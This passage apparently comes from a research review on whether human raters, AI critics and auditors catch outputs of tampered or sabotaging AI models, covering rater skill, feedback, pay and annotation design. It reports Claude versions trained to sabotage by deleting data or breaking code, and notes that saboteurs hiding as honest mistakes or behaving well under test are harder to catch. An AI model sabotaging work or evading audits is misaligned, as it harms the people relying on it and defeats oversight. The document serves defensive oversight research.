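Visible damage is the most likely explanation for the gap between Meier and colleagues' small and large models, since the raters often mentioned odd spellings and capital letters. Communication probably explains why one coding agent had the lowest success rate. Neither study provides good evidence that detection differs between model families.

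An experiment could test each explanation by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | The family | Size, training method, answer length and number of visible marks | Detection rates still differ |
| Visible damage | Whether an editor has corrected the marks | The model and the content of its answers | The gap between models shrinks after correction |
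| How the model talks | The messages around the work | The code or answer itself | Detection rates change although the work is identical |

Researchers could test the third explanation with coding agents by recording a session and showing it to new participants with the same code but another agent's messages. Participants could not ask their own questions, so this would measure the effect of what an agent says unprompted but not how well it answers a suspicious developer.

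Clean outputs should come from models that have had the same amount of harmless fine-tuning. Otherwise raters might spot the side effects of fine-tuning in general, such as shorter answers. The same raters should judge every model, in random order.

Above all, the experiment needs several altered copies of each model. If detection rates for copies of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference in detection rate between one copy from each of two families would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, even if the families were identical. The 8-point gap between Llama 8B and Qwen 7B could then easily arise by chance, and collecting thousands more outputs from the same two copies would not change that.

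## What raises the detection rate

Organisations can try to raise the detection rate by choosing more experienced raters, training them, paying them by results or giving them tools. Researchers have tested all four methods, though mostly on related tasks such as recognising machine-written articles, checking facts and finding bugs. Raters can catch more manipulated outputs simply by flagging more outputs overall, so a higher detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

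### Experience with AI writing

Russell and colleagues compared five experienced users of language models with four people who rarely used them or never used them for writing. Both groups judged the same 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o.

| | Machine-written articles recognised | Human articles wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (4 people) | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Experienced (5 people) | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

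The inexperienced raters did barely better than guessing but were almost as confident as the others (an average of 4.0 out of 5, against 4.4), so an employer can't find good raters by asking people how confident they are.

Over five such sets of articles, the experienced raters each recognised an average of 87% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human-written ones. Their majority vote misjudged only 1 of 300 articles, which was machine-written. Voting helped so much partly because the raters looked for different things. One noticed names that models tend to choose (about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned an Emily or a Sarah), while another focused on whether quotations sounded like real speech.

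The experienced raters mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations, followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%) and originality (24%). They knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas inexperienced raters suspected any fancy word. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models, while inexperienced raters assumed the opposite.

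This skill may not help much against a compromised model, which probably shares most of its common words and tidy sentence patterns with the clean version. It may not help with planted falsehoods either. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because it did not seem to be an important clue for their raters.

Raters who have used a model for a long time might be better at detecting changes to it because they know how it normally writes. A simple test would be to have daily users and newcomers judge the model's outputs alongside those of an altered copy.

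It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to experience with AI. Russell and colleagues found one excellent rater in an initial group of five, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. People who edit text for a living may read more closely than others, whether or not they use AI.

### Practice, feedback and pay

Training can help people detect AI-generated text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. About half the participants, chosen at random, were told the right answer after each pair. They judged 65.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the rest.

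Participants had to choose one passage from each pair, so the improvement with feedback could not have come from flagging more passages. Their d′ was about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. By the formulas given earlier, if they had judged passages singly and wrongly flagged 10% of the human ones, they would have caught only about 23% of the machine-written passages with feedback and 14% without.

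Feedback seems to have worked largely by getting people to drop bad rules. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, but those who got feedback did this less. Without feedback, people did worst when they were most confident, scoring below 50% at the top of the confidence scale. In ordinary work, nobody tells raters that an answer they passed came from a compromised model, so they can keep using bad rules indefinitely.

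The effect of incentives is harder to assess. Dugan and colleagues compared two sections of a university course that played their game, in which players try to spot where machine-written text begins. One section received a fixed amount of course credit for 30 minutes of play. The other earned credit in proportion to its score, but it also received a detailed guide to the signs of machine-written text. Scores in the second section rose over time (a correlation of 0.42), while those in the first did not (−0.06).

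The two sections differed in incentives and instruction, and probably in how much students practiced. Full credit in the second section required 500 points, or about 240 rounds at the average score. In an exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, although keener students may also have been more likely to read it. Some students discovered that they could earn points without effort by always choosing the last sentence, and the researchers had to filter out their answers.

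*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested pay separately. Raters checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini, and some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The bonus was much larger than the one Beck and colleagues offered, which also made no meaningful difference.

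Practice may have helped more. In a later round, raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. By then many had practised on this task or similar ones, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Majority votes improved less, by 1 to 5 points, depending on which of the paper's two starting figures is correct. These are overall accuracies, so the raters may have caught more false sentences, accepted more true ones, or both.

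### Help from another model

OpenAI researchers tested whether an AI critic could help people review code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors planted subtle bugs in Python code that ChatGPT had written. The altered code counts as compromised output, although the purpose was research. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each answer. A version of GPT-4 trained as a critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did.

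The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When contractors edited the critic's reviews, the joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's but more than those people wrote alone. The joint reviews were about as thorough as the critic's and more thorough than those people wrote alone. That comparison used mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, so it does not show how many planted bugs a person and a critic would catch together.

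McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critic's comments, and in 24% of cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without the critic, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and raters may have believed some problems that it made up.

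Critics have improved since 2024, but false alarms still take up reviewers' time. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites evidence from one open-source study that developers rejected most of the review comments AI agents made. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones. The changes also took longer to close on average. A rejected comment isn't necessarily wrong, since developers have also ignored correct warnings of sabotage.

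An AI review can also narrow what people look at. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) gave 29 professional developers small programs with planted faults, some with a review by GPT-4 and some without. The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and mostly examined the places it pointed to. They reported more low-severity issues than developers working alone, but no more high-severity ones. They also saved no time, even when the researchers secretly supplied a review that listed every planted fault. If the AI review misses tampering, its comments may therefore draw the human reviewer's attention elsewhere.

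In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem across a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some raters worked alone, some saw three suggested answers with reasons, and some worked through the question in smaller steps, most of which a model had already filled in.

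Groups of three unaided raters correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans by majority vote. This fell to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller steps, though help also reduced false alarms on safe plans. Across all the tasks, raters' accuracy on questions that the model got wrong fell from about 36% without help to 21% with suggested answers and 22% with smaller steps.

Shi and colleagues caution that they did not establish random assignment to the three conditions. The unaided judgements of plans also came from only 11 people, so a few good raters could account for part of the difference. But in the pooled results, raters given either kind of help corrected fewer of the model's mistakes than unaided raters did. Correcting those mistakes is the main reason to have a person check a model. People were less accurate overall than either of the two models tested, but corrected more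 of Claude Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. Two models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model can't fully replace a human reader.

The form of the help seems to make a difference. Jain and colleagues showed some raters only the search results and quotations that their AI fact-checker had found, and showed others its reasoning and verdict as well. These are the results for the sentences about which it was least confident:

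| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Like the tools for checking a chatbot's claims, they let people check the answer instead of giving them another opinion to accept. But once raters had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues split these results by whether the AI was right, not by whether the sentence was true, so the table does not give detection and false alarm rates.

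### Judging a model from many outputs

A rater who suspects a model can ask for more answers. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well an auditor at Anthropic could judge whole models. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions for comparison. An AI auditor put the models through test situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts.

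A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of being a saboteur above 97% and each benign model one below 50%.

Five models are too few to establish a detection rate or a false alarm rate. An auditor who catches only half of sabotaging models would still catch all three in this set one time in eight. An auditor who wrongly flags 30% of benign models would still clear both benign ones about half the time.

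The saboteurs were also easier to catch because the researchers had not trained them to conceal their sabotage. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. A model might also behave well whenever it detects a test.

The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The auditor's notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the averages hid this evidence because even the benign models often behaved erratically.

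Simple arithmetic shows when averages work. Suppose tampering affects every answer, as in Meier and colleagues' study, and a reader flags 3% of clean answers. The reader decides that a model is compromised only after flagging several of its answers.

| Compromised answers the reader flags | Answers read | Flags needed | Compromised models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
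| 61% | 1 | 1 | 61% | 3% |
| 61% | 5 | 2 | 92% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 20% | 3% |
| 20% | 20 | 3 | 79% | 2% |

Reading more answers both raises the detection rate and lowers the false alarm rate, which few other measures do. If the judgements are independent, even a reader who notices only a fifth of compromised answers becomes fairly reliable after reading 20 of them.

If tampering affects only 1 answer in 100, a batch of 300 answers has a 95% chance of containing at least one compromised answer. But a reader with the 61% detection rate would flag about 11 of the 300, compared with about 9 from a clean model. Those totals are too close to tell the models apart, as the average scores were in Anthropic's audit.

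The reader can still detect a compromised model by checking each flagged answer against a reliable source or, if the answer is code, by running it somewhere safe. There is an 84% chance that at least one flagged answer is compromised, and one confirmed case may be enough to conclude that the model is too. Checking only the flagged answers adds about 11 careful checks, rather than 300.

### Designing an annotation project

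Given these results, a project that pays people to look for compromised outputs should keep each model's outputs together in its records, even if raters see them in mixed order, so that several weak suspicions about one model can add up.

The organisers should also mix test items they know to be compromised or clean into the ordinary work, and report the detection and false alarm rates separately. About 100 items of each kind would give a rough estimate of each rate, and some of the compromised items should have perfect spelling.

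Planted items can double as training if raters learn the answers afterwards, though the organisers then need fresh items to measure progress. If bonuses depend on the planted items, they should reward both catching compromised outputs and clearing clean ones. Otherwise raters can earn more by flagging everything or nothing.

If raters have an AI critic, they should record their own judgement before seeing its comments, a measure Shi and colleagues suggest testing. The critic should also show its evidence, and Jain and colleagues' results support this. Some planted items should be ones the critic misses or wrongly flags, to test whether raters still think for themselves.

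A fair comparison between groups of raters needs the same number of ratings per question from each group. On one task, Shi and colleagues initially had about seven ratings per question from unaided raters and three from raters with help, which made working alone look better because more people had voted. On another task, their software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the aided answers. They corrected both problems before publishing, but other projects could easily make the same mistakes.

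The voting rule should depend on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the earlier example of three raters who each catch 40% of compromised outputs, with 10 compromised outputs in 1,000, acting on a single flag is better than a majority vote when a miss does more harm than about 19 false alarms. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

The figure rises to about 175 in the other version of that example, where half the compromised outputs contain a misspelling and the rest show no visible sign. To find out which version is closer to their own situation, the organisers can keep every rater's label on the planted items and count how many compromised outputs each rule would have caught.
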